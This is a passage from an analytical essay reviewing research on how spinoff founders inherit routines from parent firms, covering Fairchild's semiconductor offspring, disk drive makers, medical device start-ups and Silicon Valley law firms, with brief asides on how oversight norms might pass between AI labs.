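Charles Sporck, Fairchild's head of manufacturing, left in 1967 to run National Semiconductor. Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley*, names Fairchild's meagre stock options as a main reason. Sporck took, or soon attracted, Fairchild's director of marketing, the people in charge of marketing, producing and manufacturing its integrated circuits, and the manager of its overseas microcircuit operations. National therefore started with much of the team that had made and sold Fairchild's circuits, and few spinoffs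 can have inherited more of a parent's working routines. Sporck objected to the owner and how it paid people, so he had no reason to change the way he ran a factory.

Noyce and Moore left in 1968 to found Intel. They hired many scientists and managers from Fairchild and planned to make memory chips by the silicon-gate process, a form of MOS manufacturing that Fairchild's researchers had helped to develop. They also kept Fairchild's informality. But Fairchild had separated research from manufacturing, which had frustrated Moore for years. Klepper, citing the historian Ross Bassett, gives this separation as the reason Fairchild could not turn its lead in MOS research into products. At Intel, Moore and Noyce had no separate research laboratory, and engineers developed new processes in the factory.

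After they left, Fairchild's owner brought in Lester Hogan from Motorola. Hogan installed his own managers, and within two years some sixty former Motorola employees had followed him. Jerry Sanders, Fairchild's head of marketing, clashed with Hogan and in 1969 founded Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) with seven colleagues. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchildren*, an online guide to these companies, describes AMD's first strategy as making improved versions of popular circuits from Fairchild and Texas Instruments. Because AMD's founders kept the products but not the new management, their company may well have resembled the Fairchild of 1967 more than Fairchild did by 1970. A researcher looking for inherited routines therefore has to compare a spinoff with its parent as the founders knew it.

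### How genealogy charts overcount descent

In 1968 the journalist Don Hoefler published an article tracing 15 local semiconductor companies to Fairchild. The trade association SEMI later turned his research into a genealogy chart and kept extending it until 1986. Sources give different counts for the last edition. Laws counts 125 spinoffs, the museum says that 126 companies "were traced directly to Fairchild", and *The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions* (Kenney and Patton, 2006) gives 134 for Fairchild and its successor firms together.

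Klepper used the same chart and credited Fairchild with 24 spinoffs. The chart names all the founders of each company, but he counted only the first-listed founder's previous semiconductor employer as the parent. The rest of the hundred-odd firms are spinoffs of Fairchild's spinoffs, more distant descendants, or companies with a less prominent founder who had once worked at Fairchild.

Klepper's rule can also miss the influence of earlier employers. Hoerni helped found Fairchild, but Intersil, which he started in 1967, counts as a spinoff of Union Carbide because he worked there in between. National is hard to classify for a different reason: it already existed in Connecticut before Sporck rebuilt it in California. Klepper follows the usual practice of treating it as a new firm with Fairchild as its parent. This fits what happened, but a stricter researcher could leave National out.

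Claims about Fairchild's influence are even larger outside semiconductors. Laws and the museum repeat an estimate by the research group Endeavor Insight that 92 public technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 70% of the total in 2014, "can be traced" to Fairchild's founders and employees. The links in the museum's guide can be indirect. Oracle's founders came mostly from Ampex, a maker of magnetic recording equipment, but the guide links Oracle to Fairchild through an investment by Sequoia Capital, whose founder had worked at Fairchild, and through Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems in 2009. The founders of Google and Facebook came straight from university.

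Links of this kind accumulate quickly. Suppose that a company has three founders, each with two previous employers, and that each of the six employers independently has a 20% chance of a connection to Fairchild. The chance that at least one is connected is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. A chart of such companies would link about three-quarters of them to Fairchild, even though only a fifth of the employers had any connection to it. Adding investors and acquisitions would raise the figure further. A connection that most companies in a region share also can't explain why only some of them have a particular practice.

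### Circuit types and survival

Klepper's own figures start from the annual lists of a consulting company, Integrated Circuit Engineering, which recorded every American semiconductor producer with sales above a threshold from 1974. He could trace the backgrounds of 92 of the firms that had entered by 1986. Of the 56 in Silicon Valley, 53 were spinoffs, compared with 15 of the 36 elsewhere. He found 91 spinoffs of the firms on the lists, and 53 of these grew large enough to be listed. Fairchild was the parent of 24 of the 91, including 14 of those that were listed. The next most prolific parents were National with nine, Intel with six and Signetics with five, and all three were spinoffs of Fairchild.

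He then looked for an inherited trait in a larger group, the 623 firms that began making integrated circuits between 1965 and 1987. Fairchild was the leading innovator in monolithic circuits, in which every component is part of the same piece of semiconductor. The alternatives were hybrid circuits, which combine semiconductor parts with conventional components, and film circuits, which are made from deposited layers. Monolithic circuits eventually made up most of the market. Among Silicon Valley entrants, 92% made them from the start, compared with 47% of entrants elsewhere.

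The two groups also differed in what they had made before. In Silicon Valley, 80% of entrants had no earlier electronics product, compared with roughly 60% elsewhere, and an established maker of conventional components had good reason to begin with hybrids. After Klepper controlled for each firm's earlier products and time of entry, a Silicon Valley firm still had nearly 13 times the odds of starting with monolithic circuits as a firm outside the main electronics centres.

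Even so, the 92% figure cannot show inheritance. Nearly all the firms that Klepper could confirm as spinoffs made monolithic circuits at entry, and so had their parents, which left him hardly any spinoffs from other kinds of parents for comparison. Founders also had an obvious reason to choose monolithic circuits whatever their last employer made, since every firm that ever reached the top 20 in sales had started with them.

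Klepper doubts that new firms also learned the technology from neighbours, because entrants in New York and Boston showed no clear preference for monolithic circuits and those in Los Angeles showed only a modest one. This is weak evidence, since none of those cities had Fairchild nearby. His stronger evidence concerns the 294 firms that started with products other than monolithic circuits. Only 13% of them ever made a monolithic circuit later, and being in Silicon Valley or another cluster did not noticeably raise their chances. If firms had learned from their neighbours, some of these should have caught up.

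Klepper reports a better test, which he ran with Jon Kowalski and Francisco Veloso. They divided monolithic, hybrid and film circuits into more specific types and compared what each spinoff made with what its parent made. Parents differed in which of these types they made, so spinoffs whose parents made a type could be compared with spinoffs whose parents did not. Spinoffs were significantly more likely to make a type of circuit if their parents made it.

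This is evidence that spinoffs' product choices follow their parents', although, as with car engines, it does not distinguish inheritance from sorting. Making the same product also doesn't imply working the same way. Linear Technology and its parent, National, both made analog circuits, but the head of National's analog division founded Linear because he thought National was neglecting them.

A spinoff could also pick up know-how after it opened. Cheyre, Klepper and Veloso (2015) attribute much of the unusual mobility of Silicon Valley's semiconductor inventors to the entry of spinoffs, so a new firm could have learned a good deal from later hires. Chip History's *Intel's Founding Strategy* describes Silicon Valley spinoffs other than Intel in the late 1960s as imitating Motorola and Texas Instruments, neither of which was local.

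The survival results are similar to those for cars. Spinoffs whose parents had recently been among the top 20 producers had an 84% lower hazard of exit than other entrants. Silicon Valley firms had a hazard about 30% lower than firms outside the clusters, but this advantage disappeared once Klepper accounted for the spinoffs of leading firms.

The 84% figure is almost certainly too high. Klepper could systematically identify parents only for firms on the sales lists, which included only fairly large firms. Fairchild's 14 spinoffs that made the lists therefore count as offspring of a leading firm, while the ten that didn't are either missing from the data or in the comparison group. Klepper acknowledges the likely bias but argues that it should affect every region alike. If it does, it wouldn't undermine his conclusion about Silicon Valley's advantage, but it would still inflate the 84%.

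The figures in his earlier paper avoid most of this problem because they include the spinoffs that stayed small. Among Silicon Valley parents, 57% of the spinoffs of top-20 firms made the sales lists, compared with 44% of the spinoffs of lesser firms. Counting parents everywhere, 26% of the spinoffs of top-20 firms reached the top 20, compared with 11% for the rest. Both differences are in the same direction as the survival result, but neither is statistically significant. The 11% is only two firms out of 18, and both had founders who had previously worked for a top-20 producer. Good semiconductor firms probably had better spinoffs, but by a much smaller margin than the 84% figure suggests.

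### Spinoffs that begin in disagreement

Fairchild's founders left because they disagreed with Shockley, and many of Fairchild's employees left because they disagreed with its managers or owner. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, built a theory on this pattern. They listed the reasons for 13 leading Silicon Valley spinoffs, from Fairchild in 1957 to Cypress Semiconductor in 1982. Founders had clashed with managers or owners in eight cases and had disagreed over technology in six, and two firms were in both groups. The remaining firm, Zilog, came out of personal tensions at Intel.

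In their model a firm has to choose a strategy, x, as close as it can to the best one, θ, which nobody knows. The firm is worth

A − (θ − x)²,

so its value falls faster the further it strays. The managers begin with the same best guess. Over time each gathers evidence and tells the others honestly what it suggests, and the firm adopts a weighted average of their views.

If the managers all knew how reliable one another's evidence was, sharing it would bring them to the same opinion and nobody would leave. Klepper and Thompson therefore assume that in some firms one manager has better information than the rest and knows it, while the others give everyone's evidence equal weight. The better-informed manager listens to colleagues but moves towards their view less than they expect, so they come to disagree. In many of the case studies, the people in charge seem to have had too limited a background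 to judge new ideas well. For example, Samuel Smith, the wealthy businessman who controlled Olds Motor Works, had little experience of manufacturing.

Suppose this manager thinks the best strategy is 6, everyone else thinks it is 2, and the manager has a quarter of the influence. The firm chooses 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. In the manager's view, the firm is 3 away from the best strategy and is losing 3² = 9 in value. The manager leaves once the loss is at least the cost of starting a firm. If that cost is 12, the manager stays. If a new owner then takes away the manager's influence, the firm moves to 2, the loss rises to 4² = 16, and the manager leaves.

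The model predicts that spinoffs will be rare at very young firms, where people have little evidence to disagree about, then become more common, and become rare again as more evidence resolves the disagreements. Spinoffs should also cluster around takeovers and the arrival of outside chief executives. The parent should already be weakening when the spinoff's founder leaves, because it has been following the worse strategy, and the spinoff should then do better than the parent.

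Semiconductor firms fit the first of these well. Klepper estimates that their chance of having a spinoff peaked after about 15 years of production. An earlier study by Jack Brittain and John Freeman found more spinoffs after a company from another industry bought a Silicon Valley firm or an outsider became its chief executive. Klepper's estimates for acquisitions also suggest an increase, but with only 24 acquired firms they are too uncertain to confirm it. Fairchild was in difficulty when the founders of many of its best spinoffs left, as the model predicts.

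None of this is a severe test of the model, since Klepper and Thompson designed it to reproduce patterns that researchers had already found. They also admit that the superior performance of spinoffs follows almost directly from their assumption that the dissident is right. The case histories are also biased toward dissidents who were right, because they cover leading firms and rely partly on founders' testimony. A founder who quit over a bad idea and went bankrupt would not be in the sample.

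The theory nevertheless weakens one of the main arguments for inheritance. In this model, good parents have good spinoffs even though founders learn nothing special from their employer, because the same able manager improves first the parent and then the spinoff. Klepper's heredity model produces the same correlation by having competence pass from parent to spinoff, so we cannot tell from the correlation alone which account is right.

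The theory also suggests that founders may copy nearly all of the parent firm's routines and do the opposite only on the point that made them leave. A quarrel usually concerns one or two things, but a new company needs hundreds of routines at once, and for most of them it is easiest for the founders to do what they did before. Sporck kept his manufacturing team but rejected the owner's stingy pay. Moore and Noyce kept the silicon-gate process and Fairchild's informality but ended the separation of laboratory and factory.

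Reversals of this kind can hide inheritance from anyone measuring it. Suppose that founders with no quarrel over a practice adopt it 90% of the time if the parent had it and 20% of the time if it did not, so that q1 − q0 is 0.7. Now let a fifth of founders leave over that very practice, and let nine in ten of them do the opposite of what the parent did. Then

q1 = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

q0 = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34

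and the gap shrinks to 0.40. Most founders behave exactly as before, but the parent's practice has become a much poorer guide to the spinoff's.

Oversight norms are clearly something people at AI labs quarrel over. Someone who leaves a lab over testing will probably change the practice at a new firm, testing more if they thought the lab tested its models too little and less if they left because tests held up a release. When a norm is disputed, the subject of the quarrel may predict the new firm's practice better than the lab's own policy does.

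### Texas Instruments, and the market in 1980

Texas Instruments did not become the industry's leading parent of spinoffs, though it should have if better firms simply have more and better spinoffs. It sold the first silicon transistors in 1954, invented the integrated circuit at about the same time as Fairchild, and held 15% to 20% of the market in every year from 1957 to 1990 for which Klepper gives figures. Fairchild never had more than 13%. Across the industry, each extra percentage point of market share raised the odds that a firm would have a spinoff in a given year by about 27%.

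Yet Klepper found only three spinoffs of Texas Instruments. He found 24 of Fairchild, but the fair comparison is with the 14 that made the sales lists, because outside Silicon Valley he could generally find only spinoffs that grew large enough to be listed. Two of the three Texas Instruments spinoffs reached the top 20, as did seven of Fairchild's 14, so the two parents differed in how many spinoffs they had rather than in how well those spinoffs did.

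Disagreement may be one reason Fairchild's employees left to found their own firms. Outsiders who knew little about semiconductors controlled the company, and it went through repeated internal fights. Texas Instruments, as Kenney and Patton put it, "was not as badly managed" as Shockley's laboratory, and it never had mass resignations like those that led to Fairchild's founding. Employees may learn a great deal at a well-run company but have little reason to leave it.

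But turmoil at Fairchild can't fully explain Silicon Valley's many spinoffs. The odds of a spinoff were about five times as high for firms there as for similar firms elsewhere. With Fairchild left out of the data, they were still about 2.3 times as high, though this estimate is less certain. As in Detroit, something else about the area made it easier for employees to leave, perhaps the ready supply of venture capital or California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements.

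In 1980, National had 11% of the market, Intel 10%, Signetics 6% and AMD 5%. Together these four Fairchild spinoffs had 32%, while Fairchild had 7%. If they had simply copied Fairchild, one would expect them to have mainly taken its customers, but Fairchild's share was far below 32% even at its peak. Klepper concludes that the spinoffs must have done some things differently, and he concedes that his theory of inherited traits does not explain what those things were.

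Some of the difference was in their products. Intel built its business on MOS memories, which Fairchild had researched but failed to sell in quantity. Signetics began because Fairchild was slow to develop integrated circuits, partly because it feared competing with its own customers, who made circuits from separate components. The spinoffs also took much of their business from older makers of vacuum tubes and general electronics, several of which stopped selling semiconductors to other companies. A firm with most of Fairchild's skills but not its owner could apparently do much better than Fairchild.

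Later spinoffs dropped a more basic part of Fairchild's business, manufacturing. Fairchild had started out baking its chips in converted pizza ovens, but by 1975 a factory cost around $50 million. From the early 1980s, Kenney and Patton explain, many new companies designed their own chips and paid other firms to make them. LSI Logic, founded in 1981, was an early example. All five of its founders came from Fairchild, including Fairchild's former chief executive, and Toshiba made the chips in Japan. Factories had become too expensive for most new firms and Toshiba was willing to do the work, so the founders didn't have to disagree with Fairchild about manufacturing to give it up.

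## Disk drives and medical devices: which know-how founders carry

Klepper could compare the kinds of circuit that semiconductor firms and their spinoffs made, but not how good the circuits were. Hard disk drives, which store a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks, have an obvious measure of quality, the number of megabytes that fit on a square inch of disk. The *Disk/Trend Report*, a market research publication, covered the industry's firms and products from 1977.

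The industry also kept changing the size of its drives. IBM introduced the sealed 14-inch Winchester drive in 1973. Manufacturers brought out 8-inch drives in 1979, 5.25-inch drives in 1980, 3.5-inch drives in 1983, 2.5-inch drives in 1988 and 1.8-inch drives in 1991. The smaller drives opened markets in smaller computers. A firm could be good at packing data densely, at selling a new size early, or at both, so researchers can ask which of these abilities founders took with them.

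### Two kinds of know-how

In *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (2004), Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues scored disk drive makers on both abilities for each year from 1977 to 1997. For technical know-how, they divided the density of a firm's best drive in each diameter by the highest density anyone had reached in that diameter that year, then averaged these ratios. A firm that matched the highest density in every diameter it made would score 1, and the average score was 0.44.

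Market-pioneering know-how is the number of new drive sizes a firm was selling within a year of their first appearance, divided by the number introduced since the firm entered. A firm that entered in 1979 with an 8-inch drive scores 1. Its score drops to 0.5 if it misses the 5.25-inch drive in 1980, then rises to 0.67 if it is early with the 3.5-inch drive. The average was only 0.07 because few firms were early with any new size.

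The study counts a firm as a spinoff if at least one founder had worked for a disk drive maker in the year before the new firm started. This is looser than Klepper's rule, which depends on the main founder. Of the 153 firms that entered after 1977, 40 were spinoffs. On average, they had two or three founders from the industry, all senior. Nearly three-quarters of these founders came from research or production, and the rest from marketing or finance.

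Spinoffs scored 0.14 higher on technical know-how and 0.17 higher on pioneering than startups whose founders had no direct connection to the industry, and they survived longer than every other kind of entrant. Subsidiaries and joint ventures of existing disk drive makers had about the same technical lead as spinoffs but no clear lead in pioneering. This comparison is rough because there were few such ventures, but it suggests that access to the parent's technology did not by itself make a new firm quick to launch.

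The startups in the comparison group may have had some relevant experience. Adams, Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues (2024), in *Employee spinouts along the value chain*, point out that studies of spinoffs tend to group founders from customer or supplier firms with outsiders. Of 1,175 startups that entered the AI industry between 1980 and 2014, only 10% were spinoffs of AI firms, while 28% had founders from industries that used AI and 24% had founders from the AI industry's suppliers. Someone who left a computer manufacturer to make disk drives would have known a good deal about what buyers wanted. The gaps of 0.14 and 0.17 may therefore understate how much relevant experience helped.

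### Shelved drives and frustrated engineers

Firms with denser drives had more spinoffs, and so did firms that were early with new sizes. Agarwal and colleagues expected firms with both strengths to have fewer. They reasoned that a company good at research but slow to sell leaves promising designs unused, while one that spots new customers quickly but is weak in research can't give them what they want. In both cases, employees grow frustrated at the wasted opportunity and leave. A company with both strengths uses its own ideas, so its staff have less reason to leave and fewer openings to exploit.

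Conner Peripherals fits this explanation. Its founders came from Seagate and Miniscribe, the two largest makers of 5.25-inch drives, which had developed a 3.5-inch drive and decided not to sell it. Quantum and Control Data set up subsidiaries to make the newer sizes, partly to keep employees from leaving. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) describes more than 60 interviews with executives by Clayton Christensen, a historian of the industry. He found that leading firms had built prototypes of the smaller drives and dropped them when existing customers showed little interest. But Andrew King and Christopher Tucci found that more experienced firms were generally more likely to enter new markets, so the famous cases may not be typical.

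The statistical evidence is weaker than the stories. If T is a firm's technical score and M its pioneering score, the estimates put the logarithm of its yearly rate of spinoffs at

3.72 × T + 3.59 × M − 3.84 × T × M

plus terms for its size, its age and the state of the industry. The baseline here is a firm with average technical know-how (T = 0.44) that was never early with a new size. A firm at the technical frontier that was never early had about 8 times the baseline rate. A firm with average technical know-how that was always early had about 6.7 times the baseline rate, and a firm with both strengths had about 6.3 times.

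Agarwal and colleagues conclude that firms strong in both have fewer spinoffs than firms strong in one. But the difference between 8 and 6.3 is well within the margin of error, and it exists only at the top of the technical scale. At T = 0.8, a firm that was always early still had about 1.7 times as many spinoffs as one that never was. The formula's last term is also only borderline significant (p is about 0.05). The data give some reason to think a second strength adds far fewer spinoffs than the first, but they don't show that it keeps people from leaving.

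### What the parent's score predicts

The analysis uses the parent's scores from the year before each spinoff began, which avoids the problem that Fairchild's change of management created. On both measures, parents that scored higher that year had spinoffs that scored higher over their whole lives.

The technical effect was modest. The estimates imply that a spinoff from a parent at the frontier would score 0.075 higher than a spinoff from a parent whose drives were half as dense. That is about half of the 0.14 lead that spinoffs had over startups with no connection to the industry, so coming from any disk drive company seems to have mattered more than coming from a particularly good one.

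The difference between parents is clearer for pioneering. Among spinoffs whose parents had been pioneers, 33% became pioneers themselves (q1 = 0.33), compared with 6.8% of the others (q0 = 0.068). The relative difference is large, but a trait passed on at these rates would still fade quickly. If every firm in one generation had it, 33% of the next generation would have it, then 15% of the one after, and the share would settle at about 9%.

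Agarwal and colleagues found that technical know-how helped firms survive, but they found no sign that pioneering did. Founders may therefore have carried over a habit that did not make their companies last longer, although being early might still have won them sales. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes founders will keep practices with no obvious payoff. The habit itself is less encouraging, because a founder who has learned to be first with every product may find it hard to wait for test results.

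Only 4 of the 40 spinoffs had lower technical scores than their parents when they started, but the scoring favours spinoffs. A new company usually has one up-to-date product, while its parent's average may include older lines. A firm that is the only one making a new size of drive also automatically scores 1, because its drive is the densest of that size. Spinoffs introduced all but one of the new sizes, so this could account for some of their lead.

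Agarwal and colleagues had no detailed data on individual founders, so sorting could explain the match between parent and spinoff, as it could in Klepper's results for cars. Their 344 yearly observations of spinoffs come from just 40 companies, and each company's parent score is the same every year, so the estimates are probably less precise than they appear. However, a method that allows for repeated observations gave largely similar results.

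### Franco and Filson: working for less in order to learn

April Franco, one of the paper's co-authors, had already developed a formal model of spinoffs with Darren Filson, and they compared it with disk drive data. In their model, employees may learn their employer's know-how on the job and can then use it to start a competing firm. Job seekers know this, so they will accept a lower salary at a leading firm than at an ordinary one in exchange for the chance to learn something valuable.

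Suppose an ordinary firm pays an engineer $100,000 a year. A year at a leading firm gives the engineer a 5% chance of learning enough to start a company that would be worth $600,000 more to them than staying employed. That chance is worth 0.05 × $600,000 = $30,000, so an engineer who doesn't mind risk would work at the leading firm for as little as $70,000. The firm in effect charges its staff for its know-how through lower salaries, before any of them leave. Franco and Filson conclude that such spinoffs are efficient, because the firm that produced the knowledge has already collected payment for it.

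The model predicts that firms with better know-how will have more spinoffs, because their employees have more to learn. The disk drive data support this. Klepper and Thompson report that in both studies, better technology and earlier entry into new drive sizes went with a higher rate of spinoffs, even after the researchers controlled for firm size. But Franco and Filson did not find that spinoffs survived longer if their parents had better technology. If anything, they survived for less time. A small benefit would have been hard to detect, because there were so few spinoffs and the link between a parent's technical score and its spinoff's was modest.

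The product and sales measures in Agarwal and colleagues' study don't cover wages, so they can't confirm that people took a pay cut in order to learn. A pay cut alone wouldn't prove this either, since someone might accept less money because they like the way a firm works (sorting) rather than to learn from it.

Klepper and Thompson object more broadly that the leading spinoffs often pursued ideas the parent had rejected, as Conner did with the 3.5-inch drive. If people start firms to use what they learned, their companies should do much the same things as their old employers. Conner's founders, like Intel's, may have kept most of what they had learned and rejected only one decision, but learning does not explain why they left when they did.

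The model also doesn't imply that people will accept lower salaries to learn an oversight norm. Engineers give up salary for knowledge that will earn it back later, such as how to build a denser drive. A commitment to let a colleague stop a launch may not earn it back.

### When the working firm is gone

The engineers who left Seagate could no longer see how it did things day to day, but the company still existed. *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal* (Hoetker and Agarwal, 2007) examines what happens to a firm's knowledge when the firm leaves the industry. It uses patents, which describe inventions publicly. If other inventors needed only that description, they should use it as often after the firm's exit as before.

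Hoetker and Agarwal studied 5,179 disk drive patents from 57 firms, 40 of which left the industry, and counted how often other firms' patents cited each one every year. Before they left, the exiting firms received about as many citations per patent as the survivors, which suggests that their inventions were no worse. After a firm left, citations to its average patent fell by about 9%, though the gap eventually closed as the patents got older. PrairieTek made disk drives for only five years, but one of its patents received 106 citations in the eight years after it left the industry.

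Hoetker and Agarwal explain the drop by arguing that a working firm acts as a template. Others can watch which of its ideas it develops, how it gets around problems and what it finally sells, most of which a patent leaves out.

Citations fell further after a firm left if the patent had more inventors, which gives some support to this explanation. While the firm was active, each additional inventor raised a patent's expected citations by 3.4%, but after it left, each one reduced them by 1.6%. A patent with six inventors therefore received about 18% more citations than a patent with one while the firm was active, and about 8% fewer afterwards. Citations also fell further if the firm was older when it applied for the patent, or if the patent drew heavily on the firm's own earlier work.

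Citations could have dropped for other reasons. A firm's exit might convince people that its technology was a dead end, or make them less afraid of being sued for not citing it. Hoetker and Agarwal reply that either reason should affect all of a firm's patents equally, but the drop was larger for some patents than for others. They also found the same pattern among companies that left disk drives but stayed in other businesses, and so could still sue. Their reply is weaker against the dead-end explanation, because people could reasonably lose more interest in a failed firm's most specialised work than in the rest.

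Hoetker and Agarwal found that a firm's ideas did not spread faster after it closed, even though its exit put its engineers on the job market and people in this industry moved between companies constantly. They suggest that a company that hires one of these engineers may still need to see the old firm at work before it can make full use of what that person knows. Large teams seem especially hard to replace, since their former members may end up at half a dozen companies, each knowing only part of how the work got done.

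This suggests that routines that depend on several people may be hard to carry into a spinoff, which fits Furlan and Grandinetti's view that some routines move only with the whole team. The two or three industry veterans behind a typical disk drive spinoff probably could not have filled every role in a check that had involved designers, factory staff and a manager with the power to reject a product. The evidence is indirect, though, because Hoetker and Agarwal studied citations by other firms, not founders, and could not separate what individuals knew from what teams or whole firms knew.

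Founders have one advantage over people who study a dead firm's patents because their parent firm is usually still in business. They can hire more of their former colleagues or ask them for advice, and they can take apart the parent's latest product. But they can learn more from a product about engineering than about oversight. Nobody can tell from a finished disk drive or AI model how often someone delayed its release, or what happened to the person who asked for the delay. After founders leave a lab, they can still read its published safety framework, much as an engineer can read a patent, but they cannot watch the lab decide a difficult case.

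### Medical devices and regulatory know-how

The disk drive founders were mainly engineers who knew how to build a product and get it on sale. Founders in medical devices also have to persuade a regulator, and knowing how to do so is a large part of what they bring with them. Chatterji (2009), in *Spawned with a silver spoon?*, found that device start-ups whose founders had worked for existing device makers performed better than other new entrants. He attributes the advantage to what the founders knew about regulatory strategy and marketing, and his results suggest that it did not come from their parents' technology.

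Klepper and Thompson, whose survey includes this study, list the measures of performance that researchers have used across industries: longevity, peak market share, range of products, years until a firm first received venture capital, and valuation before an investment. The last two depend on investors' opinions, so they may partly reflect the fame of a founder's old employer, as may the capital raised by Detroit's best-funded spinoffs.

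The lack of a technical advantage also doesn't establish that regulatory knowledge caused the success. People who leave a device maker may know which surgeons will try a new product, or have friends who can introduce them to investors. Adams and colleagues similarly argue that spinoff founders in general benefit from their contacts as well as their knowledge.

Still, there is a good reason why regulatory knowledge should be valuable to a device company. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new device can go on sale. According to *FDA Device Regulation*, a guide to the process, there are three common routes to the market:

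- The FDA exempts many simple, low-risk devices from review before sale.
- Under a procedure called 510(k), a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually including clinical trials.

A developer needs FDA clearance, approval or a research exemption before using a device in people, unless the device poses little risk. Developers can meet the agency beforehand, at no charge, to discuss the likely route and the studies they plan. The time, evidence and money a company needs depend on the route, according to *Strategic Planning and Costs of FDA Regulation*, which also estimates that about 90% of fundraising relies on claims tied to regulatory milestones. A founder who has taken several devices through the process can choose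 a realistic route at the start and tell investors when to expect results. Without that experience, even a talented engineer may discover two years later that the company ran the wrong trial.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) offers evidence that these burdens fall most heavily on newcomers. It compares types of device for which the FDA had relaxed its rules with types for which it had not. Relaxing the rules led to more and better new technology, especially among small and inexperienced firms. This is consistent with knowledge of the regulator being scarce and valuable. It also implies that a spinoff's advantage should shrink if the rules become easier.

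### Passing a review and asking for one

Knowing how to pass a regulatory review doesn't show whether a founder would invite a review that nobody required. A device maker submits to the FDA because it can't legally sell most risky products otherwise. Regulatory know-how is therefore different from the oversight norm that founders of AI companies might inherit, although both involve tests, evidence and someone outside the company who can object.

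Founders can even use the same knowledge of the regulator to reduce what it examines. An experienced founder may see that a small design change would let a device qualify as equivalent to an existing one, and so avoid premarket approval. This can be sensible if the change also makes the device safer or if full trials would have taught nobody anything.

Testing a product further than the FDA requires is cheaper for a company that already employs people who can design a trial, recruit patients and keep proper records. Regulatory know-how therefore helps founders check their products more carefully, but they still need a reason to do so, such as a belief that it is right, fear of a lawsuit or a demanding customer like Fairchild's military buyer.

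Chatterji's results concern commercial performance, so they don't show whether founders inherit a willingness to accept extra checks. A researcher could test this by looking at what device companies do beyond the legal minimum. For example, some might follow patients for longer than the FDA requires, or give an outside committee the power to halt a trial when the rules don't require such a committee. If spinoffs did these things more often when their parents had done them, and the researcher could rule out sorting, that would be evidence of an inherited norm. Counting companies that had passed an FDA review would show very little, because the law requires every seller of a high-risk device to pass one.

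The same goes for AI companies that are legally required to publish their safety plans, so researchers will learn more from checks that the law leaves optional, especially expensive ones. They can also look at what a company does when a check gives an unwelcome result. An experienced founder can organise the test, but holding back the product when no regulator would have known about the result takes commitment as well as experience.

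## Law firms in Silicon Valley: the inheritance of promotion norms

Device makers must submit to the FDA, but law firms have much more say over whom they make partner. Promotion to partner is also a clear example of a norm. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) tested whether lawyers who left to found their own firms carried over their old firm's treatment of women.

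Law firms traditionally had two ranks. Associates joined from law school, or after a year as a judge's clerk, and worked for a salary. Partners owned the firm and shared its profits. After some years, the partners either promoted an associate or expected them to leave. Women became common among associates long before they did among partners, and in 1995 only 13% of American law firms had a woman partner. In Phillips's data, 54.6% of the parent firms that had employed women as associates never promoted one to partner.

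### Following firms to their first woman partner

Phillips studied law firms in ten cities from Redwood City to San Jose, using the Martindale-Hubbell directories, which list firms and their lawyers every year. He left out lawyers who practised alone. No firm in his data had a woman associate before 1963, so he limited the study to the 421 firms that started from that year on and followed them until 1996. Of these, 134 were spinoffs of other Silicon Valley law firms. The founders of the other 287 had not recently worked at a local firm, though some had surely practised elsewhere.

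He followed each firm until the directory first listed a woman among its partners. Klepper used the same method to study a firm's hazard of exit, with closure as the event. By 1996, a woman had been listed as a partner at 18 of the 134 spinoffs (13.4%) and at 12.1% of all 421 firms.

Phillips measured a parent firm's history as the share of years, from its founding until the spinoff's founder left, in which it had at least one woman partner. In his example, a lawyer joins a firm in its 15th year and leaves in its 20th to start another. If a woman became a partner in year 5 and stayed, the parent had a woman partner in 15 of its 20 years and scores 0.75. If she left in year 10, it scores 5/20, or 0.25, even though the founder arrived after she had gone. Such founders make up 26% of his sample.

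These founders help separate two ways a norm could pass from parent to spinoff. A founder might bring routines, such as a mentoring scheme, that had once helped a woman become partner and could remain after she left. Or the founder might bring an attitude learned from working with women in senior positions. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that prejudice weakens when majority and minority members of equal status work together towards a common goal. Phillips extended the idea to women of higher rank, and measured contact by the number of years a founder had worked at the parent while it had women partners. He calculated the same two measures, history and contact, for women associates.

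### The parent's history and the founder's experience

Spinoffs tended to gain their first woman partner sooner if the parent had a longer history of women partners, and later if it had a longer history of women associates, once Phillips held the history of women partners constant. For example, a spinoff's first woman partner tended to come later if the parent had employed women associates for 30 years and women partners for five than if it had employed women associates for ten years and women partners for the same five. Women's prospects were also better at spinoffs of firms that had never employed a woman lawyer than at spinoffs of firms that had employed women only as associates. Phillips argues that every year in which women hold only junior jobs makes those jobs seem the natural place for them and keeps in use the routines that hold them there.

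Years of personal contact with women partners had no significant effect, but the estimate is so imprecise that this is only weak evidence against Allport's idea. It implies that five years alongside women partners would make the rate about five times as high, with a plausible range from a quarter of the original rate to a hundred times it. Among the 100 spinoffs with no women on the founding team, contact with women partners did raise the rate and contact with women associates lowered it, though Phillips advises caution because the sample is so small. *Mind the Gap*, a study of start-up employees, argues that working for a woman founder encourages women to start companies themselves, through her example and mentoring. This is some reason to take contact seriously, although starting a firm is a different outcome from promoting someone else.

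Spinoffs as a group gained women partners at the same rate as firms with no local parent, but the rate differed greatly between types of spinoff. Spinoffs whose parents had a history of women partners had a higher rate than firms with no local parent, and those whose parents had employed women associates for more than a quarter of their existence had a lower one. Spinoffs of parents that had never employed a woman lawyer had about the same rate as firms with no local parent. Group averages could also mislead anyone comparing AI companies. If some alumni startups inherit strong oversight norms and others inherit weak ones, the group may look just like other AI startups.

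### Norms that travel inside other routines

Phillips used earlier research on law firms to list routines that spinoffs might inherit, but he did not observe any particular routine passing from a parent to a spinoff. Some of these routines directly concern women's careers. Mentors give women access to important cases and clients, and flexible schedules let mothers work the same total hours as men. But part-time work often ends a woman's chances of promotion, because the firm still expects candidates to bill the usual number of hours.

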